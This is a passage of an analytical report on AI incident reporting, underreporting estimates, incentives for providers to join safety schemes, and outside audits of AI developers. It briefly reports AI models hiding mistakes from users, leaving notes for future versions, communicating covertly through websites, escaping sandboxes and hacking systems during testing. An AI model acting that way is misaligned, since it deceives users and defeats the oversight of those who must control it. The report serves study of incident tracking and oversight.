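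The FLARE-AI form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only those relevant to the case. The reporter then chooses where to send the report from a list of suggested developers, security agencies and public databases. When Zhu and colleagues released it in July 2026, it was a working demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. For all others, the reporter has to download the report and send it. A developer that opts out can ignore a report, but if there is a copy in a public database, the developer's customers can learn about the problem and journalists or regulators may have a reason to ask questions.

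In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing reports on its own models' misbehaviour. According to a Reuters article in The Standard, the first six cases included models that hid mistakes from users, left instructions for future versions of themselves, and used websites to communicate. Employees can flag an incident, and safety teams decide whether to publish it. They can publish it before anyone has fully explained the behaviour.

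Other developers can use these reports to test their own models for the same behaviour. But OpenAI chooses what to publish, and it says the cases are not a complete account and don't show how often such behaviour occurs. Earlier in 2026 its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki, and OpenAI knew but did not disclose it. It later said it had not considered this a security incident. The new reports could become a model for the industry, but this kind of reporting provides no information about companies that don't take part.

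Of these tools, only a legal duty can compel a provider to report, and it applies only to providers the law covers. Information about other providers comes mainly from victims, researchers and employees.

### Reports from deployers and users of open-weight models

Because developers of open-weight models don't see most incidents, Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including companies that deploy models and agents. They also call for cheaper ways to report incidents, because New York's law gives some companies an incentive not to report them.

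Suppose a travel agency runs an open-weight model on a rented server, and its booking agent starts sending customers' passport details to the wrong hotels. The agency could handle the report as follows:

1. Stop the agent and save its logs, settings and instructions before restarting anything.
2. Record the exact model and version, any modifications, and the tools and permissions the agent had. Without these details, nobody can tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the agency's own software.
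3. Notify the affected customers and hotels, and any authority that data protection law requires.
4. Send a report without personal data to the model's developer and the maker of the agent software. A tool such as FLARE-AI can prepare one version for all recipients.
5. Submit a copy to a public incident database, so that other companies with the same model can find it.

Developers that sign the EU code must tell deployers and users how to report incidents to the developer, but this helps less when the developer has not signed or the model has been modified several times. Platforms that distribute open-weight models could add a reporting link to each model's page and forward reports to the people who maintain later versions.

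People using AI at home need a simpler way to report incidents. They won't fill in 30 fields, but they might press a button that attaches the model's name and its last few actions, after a chance to remove anything private. Someone who uses a downloaded model to commit fraud won't report it, so the victim, the victim's bank or the cloud host has to, often without knowing which model was involved. They should describe the method of attack and, if they don't know the model, mark it as unknown instead of guessing.

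## Drawing conclusions from incomplete incident records

Many incidents never reach a regulator or a public database, even where the rules require reporting. People still use the available records to decide which failures to fix first and which provider to trust. One good report can show that a failure exists and how it happened. The number of reports is much weaker evidence of how common the failure is, or of which provider is safest.

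### What a single report can establish

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recounts that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same location six weeks earlier. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the airlines had no way to share such warnings. The accident led to the national reporting system that NASA runs.

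United's one report contained what TWA's pilots needed to know, and acting on it didn't require a count of similar mistakes. Similarly, one account of how an agent escaped from a widely used sandbox gives every developer using that sandbox a reason to check its own setup.

Someone still has to confirm each incident report. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports in its database. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence when their estimates are checked against the flight recorder. AI developers can avoid much of this problem by keeping logs of what their agents did.

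### The chance of seeing a pattern

Suppose a failure occurs n times, and each case independently has a probability p of leading to a report. The chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With n = 20 and p = 0.1, this is 88%. An analyst may want to see five reports before calling the failure a pattern. The chance of exactly k reports is

[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

and adding up the results for five or more gives only 4%. The most likely outcome is two reports, which are easy to dismiss as isolated mistakes.

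| Probability that a case leads to a report | At least one report from 20 cases | Five or more reports from 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 71% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 76% |
| 0.5 | Almost 100% | 99% |

If each occurrence of a failure has a 10% chance of being reported, the failure has to occur 47 times before there are more likely than not to be at least five reports. For failures that could do serious harm, analysts should therefore investigate after the first credible report.

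The probability p that an incident is reported depends on whether someone notices it and then decides to report it. If a company notices half of its incidents and reports a fifth of those, p is 0.1. When p is this low, an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a company with 28 incidents would still have about a 5% chance of reporting none.

### When the same providers are always silent

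The formula assumes that every case is equally likely to lead to a report, but some providers may report nearly everything and others nothing.

Suppose ten providers have equal numbers of incidents, and one reports all of its incidents while the other nine report none. Overall, 10% of incidents are reported. If a failure occurs 20 times in only one provider's model, and that provider is equally likely to be any of the ten, the chance of at least one report is 10%. It would be 88% if each incident independently had a 10% chance of being reported. Under that assumption, 200 incidents would make a report almost certain, but a provider that reports nothing would still have filed no reports.

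If only one of ten providers reports incidents, readers may mistake a failure that affects all ten providers' models for a problem at that one company. A failure that occurs twice at each provider would appear in the record as two reports, both from the same company.

### What older reporting systems miss

Medicine has the best evidence on missing reports, because researchers can examine patients' care closely and check which drug reactions the doctors reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions that researchers found had never reached the reporting system. In the middle half of the studies, this share ranged from 82% to 98%.

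That spread matters as much as the median. An agency's 100 reports could mean about 560 reactions if 82% are missing, 1,700 if 94% are missing, and 5,000 if 98% are missing. An analyst who knows only that reporting is low could misestimate the total by a factor of nine.

Underreporting can remain high even when adverse drug reactions are serious. In five of the general practice studies, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 95% for serious reactions.

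Reporting rates can also differ widely between places. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 cases reached the national programme. At one Australian centre, doctors reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. That is about 27 reports from Canada and 58 from Australia, although the Canadian study covered about eight times as many cases. The comparison doesn't show which country reports better, because one study was national and the other came from a single centre, but it does show that raw counts of reports can be badly misleading about the number of cases.

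Reports are also not missing at random. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review, which had found that under-reporting was strongly related to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. AI companies also differ in what their staff recognise as an incident and how willing they are to admit one.

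NASA warns that the voluntary reports it collects are not a representative sample of aviation incidents, though people sometimes treat them as one. The FAA advises against using the reports to determine trends, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards. It gives several reasons why reporting is uneven, including that some people don't know about the system and some groups are more motivated to report than others. Pilots who have broken a rule may also report more readily, because filing a report within ten days can protect them from a penalty.

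Calculating an incident rate requires a measure of activity, such as the number of departures or flight hours, as well as a count of reports. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the Aviation Safety Reporting System received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. The 39% drop in 2020 does not mean that flying became 39% safer. The likeliest reason for it is that the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet.

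Even with a correct denominator, a rise in reported incidents could reflect more incidents or more reporting. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* quotes a *New York Times* analysis in which near misses in NASA's database more than doubled over a decade. The newspaper could not tell whether safety had worsened or people had reported more. AI incident counts will probably rise for both reasons as new reporting laws take effect.

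The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that analysts study lesser incidents because fatal accidents are too rare to give timely feedback. It also notes that nobody had shown that changes in the rate of lesser incidents predict changes in the rate of fatal accidents. So even a complete count of sandbox escapes might be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe.

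Some records are far more complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA, which combines one main reporting system with at least ten others. Some airlines also analyse flight recorder data from all their properly equipped aircraft, so they don't rely on pilots to report incidents. Automatic logs of AI agents' actions could also capture incidents that nobody reports, although they may not show why an agent acted as it did, just as a flight recorder can't show what the pilot intended.

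### Estimating what nobody reported

Two incomplete lists can reveal roughly how many cases are missing from both. Suppose journalists find 40 incidents in a year, companies report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The journalists found 12 of the companies' 30, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all incidents, their 40 cases imply a total of 100. In general, for lists with n₁ and n₂ cases and m in common, the estimated total is

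N = n₁ · n₂ / m.

The two lists contain 40 and 30 incidents, with 12 on both, so together they cover 58 different incidents. Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations, gives an estimated total of 40 × 30 / 12 = 100, which would mean about 42 incidents are on neither list. With only 12 matches, the estimate is imprecise. Chance alone gives a range of very roughly 65 to 130.

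The method also assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other case to be on the second. This will often be false for AI incidents, because a dramatic breach attracts journalists and is hard for a company to hide.

Suppose the true total is 100 incidents, 50 conspicuous and 50 obscure. Journalists find 70% of the conspicuous ones and companies report 50%, but each source picks up only 10% of the obscure ones. The lists still contain 40 and 30 cases, but 18 now appear on both. The estimate falls to 67, and an analyst would conclude that 15 incidents remain unseen when the true number is 48.

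Failing to match reports of the same incident can lead an analyst to count it twice. A newspaper may describe the victim while a company's report describes the model, so the analyst may not realise that both concern the same event.

| Situation, with 100 real incidents | Matches | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The sources are independent | 12 | 100 |
| Both sources notice the conspicuous cases | 18 | 67 |
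| The sources are independent, but the analyst misses four matches | 8 | 150 |

Both lists also need to cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident. If the matching is careful, the estimate is best treated as a minimum, because it can't include incidents that neither source could ever detect, such as fraud committed using a model on someone's home computer.

### Public databases of AI incidents

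The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and its editors filter them before publication. The database had collected more than 5,000 reports over eight years, according to Trustible (2026), a software company that sponsors the nonprofit behind it. Several reports can describe the same event, so this figure is not a count of incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched its AI Incident Monitor in 2023. Wei and Heim say the monitor searches the web for media reports of incidents and classifies them.

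Incident databases are useful for finding examples of a failure. A travel agency that plans to launch a chatbot can look up what went wrong with other companies' chatbots. But cases are more likely to appear if they have a visible victim, involve a famous company or happen where journalists are looking. Failures that a company finds and fixes internally will usually be missing. Wei and Heim find that such databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society.

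Comparing the two databases would underestimate the total number of incidents. People who submit cases to the first often learn of them from the same news coverage that the second collects, so the overlap would be large. It would be better to compare a public database with the confidential reports that a regulator receives. The regulator could publish the number of matches without revealing what any company reported.

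### The 80 incidents in California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit centres on the Hugging Face breach and accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations.

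OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also points to the published reports on the breach and says it notified the affected organisations. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* adds that the company promised, in its disclosure framework of 16 September, to err on the side of transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain. But according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

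Dividing the six cases in OpenAI's first batch of misbehaviour reports by 80 gives 7.5%, which is not a sound estimate of the share of its incidents that it disclosed. Some of the six, such as models that hid mistakes from users, may not count as losses of control, and OpenAI disclosed other incidents separately. Bonta's office also describes the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", a category that may differ from losses of control. Matching the lists would require knowing what each entry is.

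If the allegation is accurate, many incidents were missing from the public record, even for a company that had started to publish them. But the allegation doesn't give a failure rate, which depends on the number of test runs. Eighty losses of control in 1,000 runs would be alarming, while 80 in ten million might mean that containment nearly always worked. Severity matters too, since a single entry could be a stray web request or an attack by hundreds of agents.

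The figure of 80 also doesn't show that OpenAI is less safe than its competitors. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But the figure covers only OpenAI and comes from a state investigation, so it is not directly comparable with what other companies chose to disclose.

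Outside evaluators could provide a second source. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems. Apollo's access includes records of flagged behaviour and of interventions. But if evaluators examine only what OpenAI's monitoring has flagged, they will mostly find incidents the company already knows about, and a two-source estimate will be too low. They should also examine a random sample of unflagged runs.

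### Why an honest provider can look worse

Suppose provider A has 20 incidents and reports 16, while provider B has 50 and reports 5. A newspaper that compares the two by published incidents will call A about three times as dangerous as B, although B had more than twice as many incidents.

The two-source method can correct this if outsiders also look for incidents at both companies. In this example, they find ten at each. A had already reported eight of its ten, which implies that it reports about 80% of its incidents. B had reported only one, which implies 10%. A also has four times as many user sessions as B.

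| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents the provider reported | 16 | 5 |
| Incidents outsiders found | 10 | 10 |
| Incidents on both lists | 8 | 1 |
| Estimated total | 16 × 10 / 8 = 20 | 5 × 10 / 1 = 50 |
| User sessions | 40 million | 10 million |
| Estimated incidents per million sessions | 0.5 | 5 |

After both corrections, A's incident rate is a tenth of B's. B's estimate is fragile because it depends on a single match, and a second match would have halved it to 25. If B had reported nothing, the formula would have divided by zero and given no estimate. In that case, analysts should list the provider's incident count as unknown instead of zero.

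The share of incidents found by outsiders that the provider had already reported is a useful measure because, unlike a raw count, it doesn't penalise a provider for publishing more of its incidents. Its weakness is that a provider may report the incidents it expects outsiders to find and hide the rest.

A random check is harder to manipulate. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared voluntary reports of reactions to two eye medicines with the results of a study that actively looked for them. It calculated both figures per 10,000 daily doses to account for how much of each medicine people used.

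An auditor could likewise examine randomly chosen AI sessions and compare the incident rate with the provider's reports. But at B's rate of 5 incidents per million sessions, a sample of 200,000 would contain only one incident on average. For rare failures, the auditor should sample more heavily from the riskiest work, such as tests of agents' hacking skills, and keep those results separate from the rate for ordinary use.

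## Getting providers to join, comply and stay

A provider that joins a collective safeguard has to pay for monitoring, identity checks and staff, and if it reports its incidents, it can look worse than a provider that hides them. Before joining, it will compare these disadvantages with the benefits it would still get if the others went ahead without it.

### Why four providers join and a fifth stays out

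Suppose there are ten similar providers. Taking part costs a provider 3.5 a year, and each participant gives each of the ten providers a benefit of 1. With k participants, each participant gains k − 3.5 overall and each outsider gains k.

A group of three won't form because each member would lose 0.5. In a group of four, each member gains 0.5. If one of the four leaves, the other three would lose money by continuing, so they stop too, and the leaver's gain falls from 0.5 to 0. All four therefore stay. A fifth provider already gains 4 without paying and would gain only 1.5 by joining (a benefit of 5 minus a cost of 3.5), so it stays out.

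The economist Scott Barrett used this kind of reasoning to study environmental treaties. He called a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

| Participants | Gain of each participant | Gain of each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | No outsiders | 65 |

The stable group of four achieves only 26 of a possible 65. Each outsider also gains eight times as much as a member, so all ten would rather stay out and may never agree on which four should join.

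The group is stable only because the remaining three would stop if a member left. If they had promised to continue regardless, a member could leave and gain 3 instead of 0.5. Unconditional promises can therefore encourage others to leave.

Now suppose members also receive a benefit that outsiders don't. The fifth provider joins if this benefit is worth at least 2.5, because that raises its gain as a member from 1.5 to the 4 it would get outside. The same threshold applies to the sixth to tenth providers, since each gives up 3.5 and gets back 1 from its own contribution. A benefit of 2.5 is therefore enough for every provider to join.

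A smaller benefit can reduce membership. If it is worth 1, the net cost of membership falls to 2.5 and three members are enough to make a profit. A fourth can then leave without breaking up the group, so the stable group shrinks from four to three. Organisers who can't afford a benefit of 2.5 may do better to spend the money on making the safeguard more effective.

### Benefits for members only

Sharing threat information only with members can hurt the public. If a provider outside the scheme never hears about a jailbreak, its users remain exposed. Organisers should prefer member benefits whose loss would mainly hurt the company, such as a certificate that customers recognise, cheaper insurance or a vote on new standards.

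Some benefits also shrink when members leave. Suppose five companies run an exchange in which each member gains 1 for every member, including itself, and outsiders gain nothing. Their costs are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. With all five inside, each gains 5, so the company with a cost of 5.5 leaves. The others now gain only 4, so the one with a cost of 4.5 leaves too, and the exchange collapses one member at a time. A subsidy of 0.5 to the first company to leave would have prevented this.

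*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) describes the same kind of collapse in a formal model of institutions that share information. In that model, institutions that are more exposed to the problem and have lower compliance costs join while the group is still small, so organisers should recruit them first. The institutions with the best information can become the hardest to keep if the scheme doesn't reward them for that information.

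A more ambitious proposal would let AI developers share computing power and data through a central matchmaker that charges a fee. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), developers follow the rules because those who cheat risk being excluded from future deals. This result assumes that direct deals between developers are expensive to negotiate and verify, and that sharing is worth much more than the fee. Sharing could also speed up dangerous research. The proposal sets the fee to cover this added risk, which someone would have to estimate correctly.

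### Commitments that depend on others

A provider can also promise to take part if enough others do. Crowdfunding works this way when backers pay only if a project reaches its target. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents running companies could one day make similar promises. For instance, they might promise not to build systems above a certain capability without adequate safeguards, as long as others also refrain.

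If the ten providers agree to start only when all of them have signed, each must choose between a gain of 6.5 and nothing, so all have a reason to sign. But one refusal blocks the whole scheme. The threat to stop if someone leaves is also hard to believe, because the nine remaining members would each still gain 5.5 by continuing. If they did continue, the provider that left would gain 9, compared with 6.5 for staying.

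A lower starting point avoids the veto. It should refer to coverage instead of the number of companies, and the agreement should say who measures it. For example, a provider could promise the following:

- It will check the identity of heavy users from 1 July if providers with 80% of the relevant use have made the same promise by 1 June.
- An outside auditor will estimate the coverage.
- The promise lapses if coverage stays below 70% for three months.

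Setting the second percentage lower than the first keeps the scheme from stopping whenever coverage dips slightly.

Most existing conditional commitments are triggered by a model's capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer adds safeguards once its model reaches a defined capability. These commitments protect the public even if competitors do nothing, but the developer may bear a burden that its competitors avoid.

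In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a commitment of this kind, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of its models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

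Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites the worry of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a developer that slows down may lose commercial leadership to a rival. Gan also models how much one developer can reduce the risk of catastrophe by limiting its speed alone. In the model, three developers race towards more capable AI, and each bears only part of the risk that its own speed creates. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if all three race, which a common speed limit cuts to 6%. If only one developer keeps to the limit, the others slow down somewhat and the risk falls to 57%, a reduction about 27% as large as the one from the common limit.

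These percentages come from an illustrative scenario, and under other assumptions rivals might speed up. The model still gives some support to both sides of the argument over Anthropic's change. A pause by one company could reduce the risk considerably, but much less than a common rule would, and the company would bear the commercial cost.

Since then, Anthropic has separated the steps it will take alone from those that require others. In September, Amodei published a three-part plan for slowing AI development. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) quotes his announcement that Anthropic would take the first step unilaterally, by giving outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". This is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than pausing, so it is easier to sustain if competitors don't follow.

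### Purchasing rules

A large customer can make participation a condition of its contracts. In the ten-provider example, a government contract that earns a provider at least 2.5 a year would have the same effect as the member-only benefit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require outside audits when they buy advanced AI, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence.

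Purchasing rules work only if providers want the contract and the buyer can go elsewhere. A travel agency buys too little to impose conditions on a model provider, though an association of agencies might be able to. A holdout that sells mainly to consumers can ignore a government's purchasing rules.

The buyer also has to decide whether the rule covers only the product it buys or all of the company's services. If it covers only the product, a provider could keep full monitoring on its government service and drop it for everyone else. The government's own use would be safer, but fraudsters could still use the unmonitored services.

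### Insurance

A developer can't lose more than it owns, which weakens its reason to prevent very large accidents. Suppose it has $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $300 million would halve that chance. It would prevent $500 million of harm on average but save the developer only $50 million in expected losses, so a developer interested only in profit wouldn't pay for it.

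If the developer had to insure the full $100 billion, and the insurer set a fair price, the precaution would reduce the premium by about $500 million and pay for itself. The insurer must be able to check that the precaution exists. Otherwise the developer has even less reason to be careful, because the insurer now pays for its accidents.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists cases in which insurers inspected their customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. In other cases, insurers underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. The article therefore argues against a broad requirement to buy ordinary insurance. It favours requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that normal policies exclude, ideally through a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). It also recommends banning "pure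 captives", insurers that belong to the company they insure.

In a mutual insurer, one developer's carelessness raises costs for the others, so they have a financial reason to inspect one another. That could help a weakest-link safeguard. However, nobody has much data for pricing the risk of an AI catastrophe, and mispriced premiums could lead developers to take the wrong precautions. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

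### Voluntary schemes and legal duties

Supporters of voluntary schemes argue that companies can act before legislators agree and change a safeguard as soon as attackers adapt. Voluntary schemes may also encourage candour, as the Frontier Model Forum argues. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) point out in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that regulators may not know how risky a technology is early in its development, and that it can be hard to control by the time they find out. Strict rules may then prevent useful innovation and favour large companies over start-ups.

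Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, even when it is voluntary. According to ETV Bharat, Meta wants each company to be responsible for the safety of its own products. That approach works for safeguards a provider can run alone, but it doesn't stop a banned fraudster from moving to another service.

Supporters of legal duties argue that a law can cover holdouts and impose similar costs on competitors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises AI developers for writing their own commitments, judging whether they have kept them and changing them unilaterally. A company that competes with less careful rivals may also prefer a law. OpenAI's Chris Lehane, for example, has called on the US government to set standards and set up a regulator.

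The ten-provider example shows why a company might support a law and still refuse to volunteer. When four others take part, a provider gains 4 by staying out and 1.5 by joining. Under a law that binds all ten, it gains 6.5, so even a free rider would be better off with the law.

Whether a safeguard should be voluntary or legally required depends on its type. Volunteers can maintain best-shot safeguards, such as sharing newly discovered jailbreaks, where openness matters more than full coverage. The case for a legal duty is much stronger for weakest-link safeguards, such as a cap on the total help an attacker can get, because a single provider that opts out can defeat them. But a law only helps if it covers that provider, and a national law may not reach one abroad.

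### Who has signed what

No major developer stays outside every scheme. The table shows the position of eight companies in late 2026.

| Company | EU code for general-purpose AI | White House accord | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Members |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Did not sign | Members |
| Meta | Refused | Signed | Member |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | Signed the safety and security chapter only | Signed | Not a member |
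| Mistral AI | Signed | Did not sign | Not a member |

The EU code attracted most of these companies because it is only partly voluntary. The AI Act still binds companies that refuse to sign, so they gain less by refusing than they would without the law. Signing offers a simpler way to show compliance, but that was not enough to persuade Meta.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no such law behind it. Its sixth signatory is the chip maker Nvidia. Gan summarises its four layers:

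1. Internal controls that monitor what a company's models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent board committee that oversees the results.

The accord sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results, but according to its text, the steps might later become law.

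On 3 December, officials and the six companies set deadlines. CNA reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date, which is a weaker promise. Outsiders can check whether a company has named an auditor but may never learn the auditor's findings.

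Better audits might also lead companies to race faster. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25% cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The developers respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which offsets part of the benefit. The accord would not prevent this because it doesn't limit speed.

Companies readily sign commitments that require little of them. Apple joined the earlier White House commitments in July 2024, after 15 other companies (The White House, 2024). But the low average score in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* suggests that a scheme with fewer members and stricter checks might protect more people.

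### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to set up a permanent body for such checks. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) later reported a plan to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its working title was Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and it does not appear to have launched by early December.

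According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the planned body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody has explained how it would enforce them. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. However, US law requires most brokers to join FINRA, which a government agency supervises, whereas an AI developer that disliked the new body's standards could leave.

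Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the plan's failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told them to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further.

Membership was still undecided in September. The planners did not expect to assess Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round, though the standards could cover those developers' models later if the models became capable enough. Some in the industry feared that the Authority would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-weight developers, which might have little say in the standards. The founders could reduce this risk, and some of the antitrust concerns, by giving outsiders a vote and publishing the criteria for admission.

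### A model of commitments with penalties

Han and colleagues studied whether voluntary commitments could work if members were penalized for breaking them. In their model, two teams race to develop an AI system. A careful team pays for safety measures in every round. A careless team skips them and works faster, but it may cause a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

Suppose careless teams work 1.5 times as fast and have a 50% chance of disaster. With the paper's other values, two careful teams gain about 51 each per round and two careless ones about 39 each. If only one is careless, it gains about 76 and the careful team less than 1. Each team therefore has a reason to be careless, although both gain more when both are careful than when both are careless.

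At this speed, the conflict exists when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the model's teams learn to be careful without outside pressure. Below 33%, carelessness produces more total benefit, so a rule that always punished it would do harm.

Each team can then offer to be careful, but the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A team that refuses faces no penalty, while one that agrees and then breaks its word loses speed. Either the other team or an outside institution can impose this penalty, but a team that does so also slows down. In one version, the team that broke its word drops from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher is still ahead. In another, the punisher loses all its speed.

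Han and colleagues modelled races in which teams copy the strategies that earn the most. They found that commitments with penalties led to socially beneficial outcomes in all the short races they considered. In the range where the conflict exists, commitments made teams more careful than penalties alone did.

This supports voluntary schemes that punish broken promises, but the model makes several favourable assumptions. In the model, a team can tell when its partner has broken the agreement, while a real provider rarely sees how a competitor handles misuse. A disaster in the model harms only the careless team, not the public. Most careful teams also become careless if their partner refuses to commit. If AI providers did the same, they would abandon their safeguards whenever a competitor refused to commit.

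### Finding members that do not comply

Expulsion can be a weak threat. In the ten-provider example, a member that secretly stops applying the safeguard saves 3.5 a year and loses the benefit of 1 it got from its own contribution, for a net gain of 2.5. If member-only benefits are worth exactly 2.5 a year, honest members are no better off than outsiders, so a member expelled for cheating is no worse off than if it had complied.

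If the benefits are worth 4, honest membership is worth 1.5 a year more than staying outside, so a member expelled for five years loses 7.5. A member then gains nothing by cheating for a year if the chance of getting caught is at least 2.5 / 7.5, or one in three. If the penalty is a fine of 10 instead, a one-in-four chance is enough. Organisers therefore need larger benefits to keep members honest than to attract them, or else a penalty that members accept when they join.

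Outside auditors can detect cheating only if they have enough access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the researchers recommend as the next goal for leading developers, auditors get more confidential information and assess the whole company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but audits at the top two levels are not yet possible.

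Auditors also need independence from the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties, observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry, and answer to a body that can withdraw their accreditation. They also want audit results to expire when a major change makes them outdated. If a company weakens a safeguard after an audit, the earlier approval is little evidence that the safeguard still works.

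An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer and can notice changes between audits. But someone who works with the same engineers for months may become reluctant to criticise them. Rotating evaluators reduces this risk, though each new one has to learn the company's systems.

Employees may know that a colleague has switched off a safeguard long before an auditor does. Besides the legal protection for people who report incidents, a scheme can give employees a confidential way to contact the auditor. The auditor should also choose whom to interview instead of accepting the company's list.

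Outsiders can use published data to decide which members to examine. Each member could report the share of its traffic under the safeguard, the share of customers with an exemption, and how long it takes to act on a warning. Members could also agree to test one another with harmless imitations of banned requests. If a member really blocks 80% of such requests, it would block ten or fewer out of 20 only about three times in 1,000, so a result that low would justify an audit. The requests should come from new accounts, because a member that recognised the test could apply the safeguard only to the tester.

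### What OpenAI's evaluators may see

OpenAI says that its agreements with four outside evaluators support its commitments under the White House accord. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can receive source code, training data, technical documents, unfinished models and access to monitoring systems. They can also talk to the researchers and engineers responsible. ITPro describes the evaluators' assignments.

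| Evaluator | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two assessments that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards |
| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests after training |
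| Goodfire | Models during training, to help find faults and improve their behaviour |

This is much more than an outsider can learn from a public model. But each evaluator has a specific task, so their combined work may not amount to the company-wide assessment that Brundage and colleagues recommend. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. OpenAI calls this a first phase, with reports and longer placements to follow.

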